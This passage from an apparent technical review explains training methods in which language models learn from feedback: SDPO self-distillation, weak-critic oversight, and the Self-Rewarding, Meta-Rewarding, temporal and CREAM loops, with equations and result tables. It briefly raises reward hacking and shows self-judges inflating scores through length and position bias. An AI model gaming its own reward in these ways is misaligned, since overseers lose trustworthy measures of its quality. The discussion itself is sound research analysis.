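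The two papers report opposite side effects of Critique Fine-Tuning on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise formatting instructions. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that it cut the Llama model's score from 76.9% to 55.6%, while Wang and colleagues had reported a rise from 26.6% to 33.5%. Wang and colleagues started with a base model that had little instruction-following ability to lose, whereas the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions.

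| Method | What the student learns to produce | Source of the critique or feedback | Source of the training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique Fine-Tuning | a critique | stronger model | stronger model |
| Critique-Guided Distillation | a corrected answer | stronger model | stronger model |
| SDPO | token probabilities | tests, error messages or the model's own successes | the same model |

### Scoring the same tokens twice

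A verifiable reward tells the policy only that its program failed. The computer that ran the program usually returns more than that, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that caused it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed SDPO to learn from this text. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a question $x$, as in GRPO.
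2. The environment checks each answer and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message or a failed test. If another answer in the group was right, the feedback can include it as a sample solution.
3. The same model reads the question again, this time with $f$ in its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer. The training program feeds it the original answer and records the probability it gives to each possible next token. In this role the model is the self-teacher.
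4. Training moves the policy's probabilities, computed without $f$, towards those of the self-teacher.

The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two at every position $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The stopgrad operator treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed targets. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the model ignore the feedback.

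The gradient of this loss has the same form as a policy gradient, with a separate advantage for each candidate token $v$:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))` and receives the feedback "Don't include n." Most of the program is still fine, so the student's and self-teacher's probabilities differ mainly where the range has to change. Suppose that after `range(1, n` the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the closing bracket 0.05, while the self-teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plus sign then has an advantage of $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$ and the bracket one of $\ln(0.8/0.05) \approx +2.8$. Training makes the plus sign less likely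 and the bracket more likely, which corrects the program. Where the student and the self-teacher give a token the same probability, its advantage is zero.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so in a failed program it makes the right tokens less likely along with the wrong ones. When every program in the group fails, GRPO has no training signal. SDPO can still learn then, if the error messages change the self-teacher's predictions.

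Scoring adds little time because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, whereas it has to write an answer one token at a time. To save memory, the program compares only the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest into one term.

In SDPO, the model's judgement is the difference between its predictions with and without the feedback, so the model doesn't need to give a verdict or write a critique. External feedback shows that something went wrong, and SDPO uses the difference in predictions to identify which tokens were responsible.

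### Results against GRPO

The main test used 131 contest programming problems from version 6 of the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4 scores 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but that comparison is uneven because their model was trained on these same problems, with access to half of the tests. GRPO training used the same problems and tests, so the 7.6-point difference between the two methods comes from a fair comparison.

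After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own successful answers alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%. It also made the self-teacher more likely to repeat the original mistake. The self-teacher's own answers produced the same test output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the attempt in the prompt.

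SDPO's gain over GRPO comes partly from richer feedback and partly from giving each token its own advantage. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each answer, so that all its tokens received the same value, as in GRPO, SDPO still did better than GRPO. Using separate advantages improved it further.

SDPO can also be used when the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong. It then uses the successful answers in a group as feedback for the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, with Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. About 70% of the total difference comes from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with Olmo3, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. SDPO's average advantage across the other nine was small, and GRPO did better in biology with both models.

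SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family and was slight for the smallest models. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weighted mixture of the SDPO and GRPO advantages helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

### A teacher that changes slowly

If the self-teacher always has the policy's latest weights, any error that the policy picks up enters the teacher at once, and the teacher then reinforces it. Hübotter and colleagues slow this down by using an average of the policy's past weights:

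$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. They also tried a "trust-region" teacher, which mixes the current teacher with the initial one. These are the results on LiveCodeBench over the first 90 steps:

| Self-teacher | Best accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
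|---|---|---|
| Latest weights | 36.1 | 29.8 |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Moving average | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Trust region | 50.6 | 45.6 |

Training eventually diverged when the teacher used the latest weights. Averaging the teacher's weights therefore regularises training, similar to the KL penalty in learning from human feedback. The penalty keeps the policy near a fixed reference model, while averaging keeps the teacher, which supplies the training signal, from changing too fast.

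Slowing the teacher's updates clearly matters, but the evidence for updating it at all is weaker, since the frozen teacher came within two points of the best one. After 90 steps at $\alpha = 0.01$, the initial weights still make up about 40% of the average, so these runs may have been too short to show much difference.

The student can still outperform its initial teacher. Before training, the self-teacher solved 42.5% of the problems when it had error messages and sample solutions in its prompt. After 60 training steps, the student solved 48.3% without either in its prompt. The student bootstrapped in the sense that it didn't learn from a stronger model, although the tests provided new information throughout training.

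### Learning before the first success

SDPO's advantage is clearest on problems the model almost never solves. GRPO can't learn from such a problem until one attempt succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues took nine LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They trained the model on one problem at a time, updating its weights after every 16 attempts.

Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a method that kept the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt, much as Reflexion does. That method's prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and it then had to drop the oldest feedback. SDPO doesn't have this limit because it stores what it learns in the weights. It also solved a problem that neither of the other methods solved, first succeeding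 on attempt 321, after 20 updates.

The self-teacher couldn't solve these problems at the start either. Its accuracy was below 1% on almost all of the hard problems tested and zero on 78% of them, so it wasn't passing on solutions it already had. A model can apparently use an error message to find a bad line even when it can't write the whole program, and enough local corrections sometimes produce a working program.

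Nine problems are a small sample, and this kind of bootstrapping needs informative feedback. If the environment reports only failure and no attempt in the group has succeeded, the self-teacher gets no useful information, so its predictions can't guide the student. In that case SDPO makes no progress, just like GRPO.

### Training on the revision

Feedback can also come from a person or another model, and a system can learn from the revised answer instead of re-scoring the original. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where critiques are available during training but not at test time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second, written after the critique, but did little for the first, because the policy learned to rely on the critique.

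Their self-distillation method takes the revised answer $y_1$ and trains the policy to give it in response to the original question $x_0$, without the critique. It weights each revision by

$$A = R(y_1) - \mathrm{mean}\big[R(y_0)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and the mean runs over the first attempts. Suppose that two of eight first attempts are right and that all eight revisions are. If the method compared revisions with each other, as GRPO does, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing just when the feedback had worked best. Compared with the first attempts, each revision has an advantage of 0.75.

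The model wrote the revisions with access to the critique, so they come from a different distribution than the answers it writes without it. The standard correction multiplies each update by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with it. This ratio becomes unusable over a long answer. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. Song, Chen and colleagues found that training worked better without the correction, even though leaving it out introduced some bias.

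Their other method trains the policy to predict the critique while it learns from rewards, which resembles Critique Fine-Tuning on the model's own answers. They report that both methods beat GRPO and other baselines on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Hübotter and colleagues' experiments suggest that re-scoring works better than imitation, at least for code. Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful answers reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, against 48.8% for SDPO, but that baseline had no advantage weights.

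### What the self-teacher should see

SDPO is a form of on-policy self-distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model, the self-teacher, scores the model's own answers. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, count more than two hundred papers on on-policy self-distillation by August 2026 and review those on mathematics. In much of that work, the self-teacher sees a reference solution instead of an error message. Their main concern is that the model gets more answers right on average but finds fewer distinct ways to solve a problem. In one study they cite, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

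The advantage formula partly explains this. The log ratio rewards tokens that the extra information makes more likely and penalises tokens that it makes less likely, whether or not they were mistakes. Suppose a student working through a hard problem writes "wait" with probability 0.2. A self-teacher that has already seen the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so it gives "wait" a probability of 0.02. The advantage is −2.3, about the same as for the wrong plus sign in the Python example. Training then removes the habit of stopping to reconsider, which the student needs because it won't see the solution at test time.

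Robert and Qader cite experiments in which this kind of training lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms, though it helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. This raises doubts about an apparent strength of SDPO, that its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, and the accuracy figures on their tasks mostly support them. But when SDPO has no error messages, its self-teacher reads a complete successful answer, which is close to the kind of information that lowered accuracy in mathematics. Sampling that answer from the model's own successes also favours solutions that are already common.

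Robert and Qader conclude that extra information helps only if the student could work it out at test time. By this rule, hints, plans and comments on specific errors are safer than final answers and full solutions. The rule fits the results they collect, but they go too far in listing it among the field's established findings. No study has compared all these kinds of information under the same conditions, and they concede that the literature only partly supports their ranking.

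Kara and Ersoy (2026) provide the best direct comparison in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems and varied only the text given to the self-teacher, with GRPO as a baseline. This text was either a reference solution or a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones.

| Training | Average accuracy over 12 answers (%) | Majority answer correct (%) |
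|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 |
| Self-teacher with reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 |
| Self-teacher with step-by-step critique | 35.83 | 56.67 |

The token advantages suggest why. A reference solution uses different wording and often a different method, so it made nearly every token of the student's answer less likely, even when the whole answer was right. The critique, which copied the student's correct steps, produced a sharp negative advantage at the error and positive advantages on those steps. When the critique only labeled a step correct without copying it, the advantages on that step turned negative again.

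The test set had only 30 problems, so the 13-point lead in majority answers is a difference of four problems. Kara and Ersoy also used those same problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure. The critic was a separate 32-billion-parameter model that could see the reference solution, so this version of self-distillation is much less independent than SDPO.

Newer work gives the critic similar help. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), the critic's prompt states that the answer is wrong and includes a correct solution, and the critic must quote at most ten words from where each error occurs. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also links each claimed error to a numbered segment and a quotation, and one of its prompts includes both these claims and the correct answer. The critic in such systems mostly has to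 locate a known error, which is easier than deciding whether there is one.

Findings also conflict on whether SDPO or GRPO causes more forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues tested their LiveCodeBench models on unrelated tasks, where the average fell from 43.5 to 42.4 after SDPO and to 41.8 after GRPO. Robert and Qader cite a study in which a model learned several tasks in succession. There, SDPO specialised quickly and then collapsed, while GRPO retained more. A single round of training may be too short to reveal the problem.

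### Weaker critics and oversight

All the critics so far were at least as capable as the model they helped, or had access to test results or a known answer. Scalable oversight deals with cases where neither is possible, and people or weaker models must supervise a system whose work they can't fully check. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the weaker model to critique answers rather than label or grade them. The critic might point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking, and leave the stronger model to work out the correction.

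In the first experiment, which involved no training, the strong model answered, the weak one criticised the answer, and the strong one revised it. On 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% by itself and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%. With the smaller model's critiques, Qwen3-8B solved 75%, or two more problems. On IFEval, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score from 61.6% to 72.1%.

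It is hard to tell how much of this came from the critiques. The revising model had two tries at each problem, and Jin and colleagues report no test in which it revised without a critique or criticised itself. They did test deliberately bad critiques, choosing where possible ones that had turned a right answer wrong. These are the shares of questions for which at least one of 16 final answers was right:

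| Phi-4 14B | IFEval (%) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| Revision with the weak model's critiques | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Revision with the worst critiques | 88.0 | 83.3 |

On IFEval, about four-fifths of the gain remained even with the worst critiques, so most of the gain probably came from the second try. On the science questions, there was no gain with the worst critiques, which is better evidence that the content of a critique matters.

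The training method, on-policy critique distillation, trains the strong model to keep the benefit without a critique in its prompt. In each round, the strong model answers, the weak model criticises and the strong model revises. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. The strong model with the critique in its prompt then acts as self-teacher for the same model without it, as in SDPO. Each round uses fresh answers, so the critiques address the model's current mistakes. Jin and colleagues report that the strong model improved over successive rounds on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

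This supports the idea that a supervisor can be useful without being able to do the task. But the earlier condition for useful revision still applies, so a weak critic's false alarms do more harm as the model it supervises improves. A model that is right 95% of the time gains from revision only if it fixes wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

The training method filters out misleading critiques by checking whether the revised answer is correct. On tasks where nobody can check the answer, the weak supervisor would have to judge which revisions to trust, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

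## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the model ranks its own answers

SDPO needs a test, an error message or a known answer. Requests for advice or an essay come with none of these, and earlier work on them used a judge that stayed the same throughout training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the judge is the model being trained. It answers requests and ranks its own answers, training moves it towards the answers it ranked highest, and the updated model ranks the answers in the next round.

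### From four answers to one training pair

The starting point was Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, with two small sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The first set taught answering, with 3,200 requests and highly ranked human answers. The second taught judging, with 1,630 examples. People had ranked the answers in it but hadn't explained their rankings, so a model fine-tuned on the first set wrote a justification and a score for each answer. Yuan and colleagues kept the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round has five steps:

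1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts that resemble the seed requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times over, and the program averages the three scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. If their scores are equal, it discards the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model takes over steps 2 and 3.

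The judging prompt builds the score point by point. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point is for a clear, well-organised answer in the voice of an AI assistant, and the fifth is for expert, closely tailored content with nothing superfluous. A model trained only on the answering data agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used this prompt, but on 26.6% when it used an earlier prompt that described five levels of quality.

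Suppose the prompt asks how to keep basil alive on a windowsill, and the model scores its four answers as follows:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | none |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | none |
| C | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | rejected |
| D | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | chosen |

DPO uses only the ranking of D above C and ignores the two-point gap in their scores. Suppose training raises the log-probability of D by 3 and lowers that of C by 5, compared with the model at the start of the round. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the DPO formula gives D a preference probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, so the loss still pushes their log-probabilities further apart.

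Without the judging examples, the model gave most answers a 4, and the first round yielded 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964. The contrast between good and bad answers also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers with perfect scores and left out the rejected ones, it didn't improve.

### Results, and who measured them

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Agreement with human rankings (%) | Average answer length |
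|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (seed data only) | 9.94 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| M2 (one round of self-reward) | 15.38 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| M3 (two rounds) | 20.44 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the 805 prompts in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The researchers also compared answers themselves, on only 50 prompts and without knowing which model had written each answer, and likewise found that later models had a larger advantage over the fine-tuned baseline. They used Claude 2 to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop each round of training, so an outside model had some influence on training as well.

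Answers became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the win rate. From M1 to M3, accuracy fell on two tests with fixed answers, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions. The researchers ran the loop in a single setting, did no safety evaluation and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

### The hope for an improving judge

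A learned reward model stops improving when its training ends, so the quantity and quality of the human preferences it was trained on limit what the policy can learn. Yuan and colleagues expected a model that judges its own answers to avoid this limit, because judging is a form of instruction following. As the model gets better at following instructions, it should also get better at judging, and so produce better training pairs that improve it further. They called this "a kind of virtuous circle", although they expected it to level off in practice.

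The judge improved mostly before the loop began. Adding the judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-reward added another 3 points. M3 was no better than M2 on a stricter measure, the share of prompts on which the judge put all the answers in the same order as humans did. The experiment had no run in which M1 kept judging while the policy changed, so it can't show that the better judge caused the better answers.

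Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran such a control with Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts. They measured the judge's self-reward fidelity, which is how often it agreed with GPT-5 on the policy's own answers. Corrupting some of the judge's labels lowered fidelity to 72.1%. After an identical first update, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 when the judge stayed frozen. With uncorrupted labels, fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1% over three rounds. A shared judge can therefore improve with the policy, but it can also turn a moderate number of bad labels into a much larger loss.

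### Training the judge on its own judgements

In the original loop, only the seed data trains the judge directly. Several of the same researchers tried to fix this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) by giving the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each one 11 times. They used the average scores to form answer pairs, much as before. For judge training, they chose the answer whose 11 scores varied most, a sign that the judge was uncertain about it. The meta-judge then compared every pair of judgements of that answer, in both orders. A win counted for less if the winning judgement was shown in the position that usually won. If the judgement shown first won 60 of 100 comparisons, a win for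 the one shown first counted 0.4 and a win for the one shown second counted 0.6. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings and used the judgements with the highest and lowest ratings as a DPO pair. They trained the model on answer pairs and judgement pairs for two rounds, then on answer pairs alone for two more.

The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and include a statistical adjustment for response length. Both methods used the length control described later.

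| Round | Self-rewarding (%) | Meta-Rewarding (%) | Meta-Rewarding judge's agreement with human rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 63.0 |

Ordinary self-rewarding produced most of the improvement. Adding the meta-judge raised the score by another 0.6 points in round 3 and 4 points in round 4, though the two methods also used different length settings in round 4. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

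The judge's agreement with people peaked in round 2 and then returned to its starting level. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes this to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test. This is plausible because the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the model's own answers rose, but ordinary self-rewarding ended at almost the same level of agreement with GPT-4 (64.4% against 64.5%). The results are therefore stronger evidence that training on judgements improves answers than that it does so by making the judge more accurate, as intended.

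### Judging one step at a time

Self-rewarding had done little to improve models' mathematical reasoning. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring a whole solution is unreliable and too coarse. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step. The gap probably overstates the advantage of comparing steps, because two judges are more likely to agree by chance on a choice between two options than on a score. But GPT-4o was also more consistent with itself when it compared steps (0.84) than when it scored solutions (0.72).

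Even an accurate score for a whole solution penalises the correct steps of a rejected answer along with the wrong ones, much as GRPO does with tokens. Process-based self-rewarding instead takes the earlier steps as given and compares only continuations. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs, and each candidate's score is the number of others it beats:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,s_i \text{ beats } s_j\,]$$

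The best and worst candidates form a DPO pair, with the problem and earlier steps as the prompt. The best candidate also becomes the next step of the solution. If all six candidates have the same score, the program goes back a step.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with two Qwen2.5-Math models. These are average scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and method | After seed training (%) | After three rounds (%) |
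|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, whole answers | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72 billion parameters, whole answers | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72 billion parameters, steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

The averages give small tests the same weight as large ones. For the 72-billion-parameter model, about four-fifths of the gain comes from eight more correct answers on two competitions with a combined 70 problems. On MATH, a much larger test, that model gained only one point, though the smaller model gained nearly four.

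This loop also depended on outside judges to get started. A reward model trained on human labels for individual steps selected the seed comparisons, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgements. The researchers kept a comparison only if o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same verdict when the order was reversed. After learning from about 4,200 of these examples, the larger model judged 95.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, and the figure was the same three rounds later. Its mathematics still improved over those rounds, which is some evidence that a model that starts as a good judge can get better at answering without getting better at judging.

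### Length, position and familiar text

As with other AI feedback, a self-judge's consistent biases do more harm than its random errors, because DPO teaches them to the policy.

A preference for length is the best documented of these biases. Suppose the judge effectively adds 0.3 points per paragraph. A two-paragraph answer worth 4.0 then scores 4.6, while a four-paragraph answer worth 3.8 scores 5.0 and becomes the chosen answer. Over many such pairs, the policy learns to write longer answers, and if the judge's bias persists, it again favours the longest of these. That would produce the kind of growth in length seen in M2 and M3.

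The length control in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with similar scores as equally good. With $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ for the highest and lowest scores, the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one within the same distance of the bottom. In the basil example, $\rho = 0.2$ sets the upper limit at 4.27, so A and D both qualify. If A is shorter, it replaces D as the chosen answer, while C remains the rejected one.

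The same researchers measured the effect by repeating the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding with different settings:

| Setting | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control ($\rho = 0$) | 36.1 | 34.7 | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.4 | 35.5 | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 32.0 | 35.8 | 1,806 |

The model that wrote the longest answers ranked first before scores were adjusted for length, four points ahead of the model that wrote the shortest, but ranked last afterward. GPT-4 was the evaluator here too, which is a reason to doubt how much of M3's original win rate reflected better answers. Comparing steps may not remove the bias toward length either. As Zhang and colleagues trained their larger model, its MATH solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became more than 50% longer. They interpret this as a sign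 of higher-quality steps, but also link it to the model's preferences as a judge.

Position bias arises only when a judge compares two texts directly. It can't affect the answer pairs of Yuan and colleagues, whose judge scores each answer separately, but it can affect comparisons of steps or judgements. If the program shows each pair only once, a judge that favours the first text can label the worse one as preferred. Showing the pair in both orders turns such a verdict into a tie, which prevents the false label but provides no preference to train on.

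Training made this bias much worse in the meta-judge. It chose the judgement shown first 43.9% of the time in the first round and 68.1% in the second. When both judgements gave the same score, the figure rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. The meta-judge also chose the judgement that gave the higher score more often, in 97.7% of cases, up from 63.0%. The judge learned from these choices to give higher scores, and its average for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With nearly every score close to the maximum, good answers became harder to tell from very good ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* names position bias as an obstacle to further progress in the third round. Meta-judges don't reliably remove the bias in other settings either. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) reports only modest improvements.

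A third bias is a judge's preference for its own text or for text like it. Silva and colleagues list it among the common faults of language-model judges, but the self-rewarding experiments didn't isolate it. The closest measurement comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that better solvers more often accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own model family.

In ordinary self-rewarding, the same model writes all the candidates, so a general preference for its own text can't decide between them, but the judge can still favor familiar phrasing. For example, one answer about basil might repeat the usual advice on light and watering in a numbered list, while another correctly suggests that the pot is overcrowded and needs splitting. If the judge prefers the first because it resembles what the model usually writes, DPO makes such answers more common, and they become even more familiar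 to the next judge. The result would be sharpening, with the model growing more confident in its habits and less likely to produce unusual but better answers.

### When the two answers grow alike

As the policy improves, even its worst answer to a prompt may be quite good. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the chosen and rejected answers from Llama-3.1-8B over four rounds of self-rewarding. The gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank to a ninth of its initial size, and Llama's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

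The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this weakens training. With $\hat r$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO formula,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first gradient in the square brackets makes the chosen answer more likely, and subtracting the second makes the rejected answer less likely. If the two answers are identical, the gradients cancel exactly. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, as the two answers' representations get closer, the bracket shrinks at least in proportion to the distance between them. They call this a collapse of training, but the win rate in their own runs was still rising in the fourth round, so those runs hadn't reached that point.

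Unreliable labels may cause trouble sooner than vanishing gradients. Suppose each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If two answers differ in quality by 1 point, the judge ranks them correctly 92% of the time. If they differ by a ninth of a point, the rate falls to 56%, which is close to chance. A small bias towards length then affects the choice more than quality does.

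Temporal self-rewarding keeps the two answers apart by taking them from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers, and the current model scores all 14. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
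2. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the improved pairs, and the program discards the future model.

Since each round trains two models, the researchers compared two rounds of the full method with four rounds of the others:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Rounds | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
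|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| With rejected answers from the initial model | 4 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| With the future model as well | 2 | 29.4 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain comes from letting the initial model supply rejected answers. The method also helped Qwen2.5-7B a great deal, but with Llama-3.1-70B it raised the win rate by less than a point and the length-adjusted win rate by about three points. The method may also let self-preference affect the training pairs more directly, because the current model now compares its own text with an older model's. If it rates the older answers too low, some good ones will become rejected examples.

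Wang, Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate model built for judging. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, with both ordinary and temporal self-rewarding. In the first round of the Meta-Rewarding experiments, however, a larger outside judge did worse than the self-judge. Answer pairs selected by a 34-billion-parameter reward model led to a length-adjusted win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the self-judge. The researchers suspected that the larger judge had its own length bias.

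## CREAM: agreement between successive judges as a regulariser

DPO ignores how much better one answer is than the other, so a self-rewarding loop trains as confidently on a near-tie as on a clear win. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that this overconfidence is why the loop goes wrong in models of about 7 billion parameters. DPO pushes the probabilities of two equally good answers apart, and the next model carries that arbitrary preference into its own rankings.

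If several independent judges ranked two equally good answers, they would often disagree, which would suggest that the preference label is unreliable. A self-rewarding loop has no outside judges, so CREAM has the current model and the one from the previous round rank the same answers. Wang and colleagues expect noise to change the order of equally good answers between rounds, but expect the order to stay the same when one answer is really better. When the two models disagree, CREAM therefore trains on less confident labels.

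### Turning two rankings into a softer label

Models of this size are poor at scoring answers on request, and in Wang and colleagues' tests a loop with a judging prompt got worse from the first round. They use the score implicit in DPO instead:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the initial one, so the score measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The current model writes five answers to a prompt and ranks them by $r_t$. The previous model's probabilities give a second ranking, by $r_{t-1}$. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares the two rankings, and CREAM rescales it to a consistency rate $C$ between 0 and 1:

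$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Suppose the current model ranks five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from best to worst, and the previous model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Of the ten possible pairs, the models disagree on 1 against 2 and on 4 against 5, and agree on the other eight. So $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$ and $C = 0.8$, which is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order.

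Answer 1 becomes the chosen answer $y^+$ and answer 5 the rejected answer $y^-$. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO with reverse DPO, which swaps the two labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

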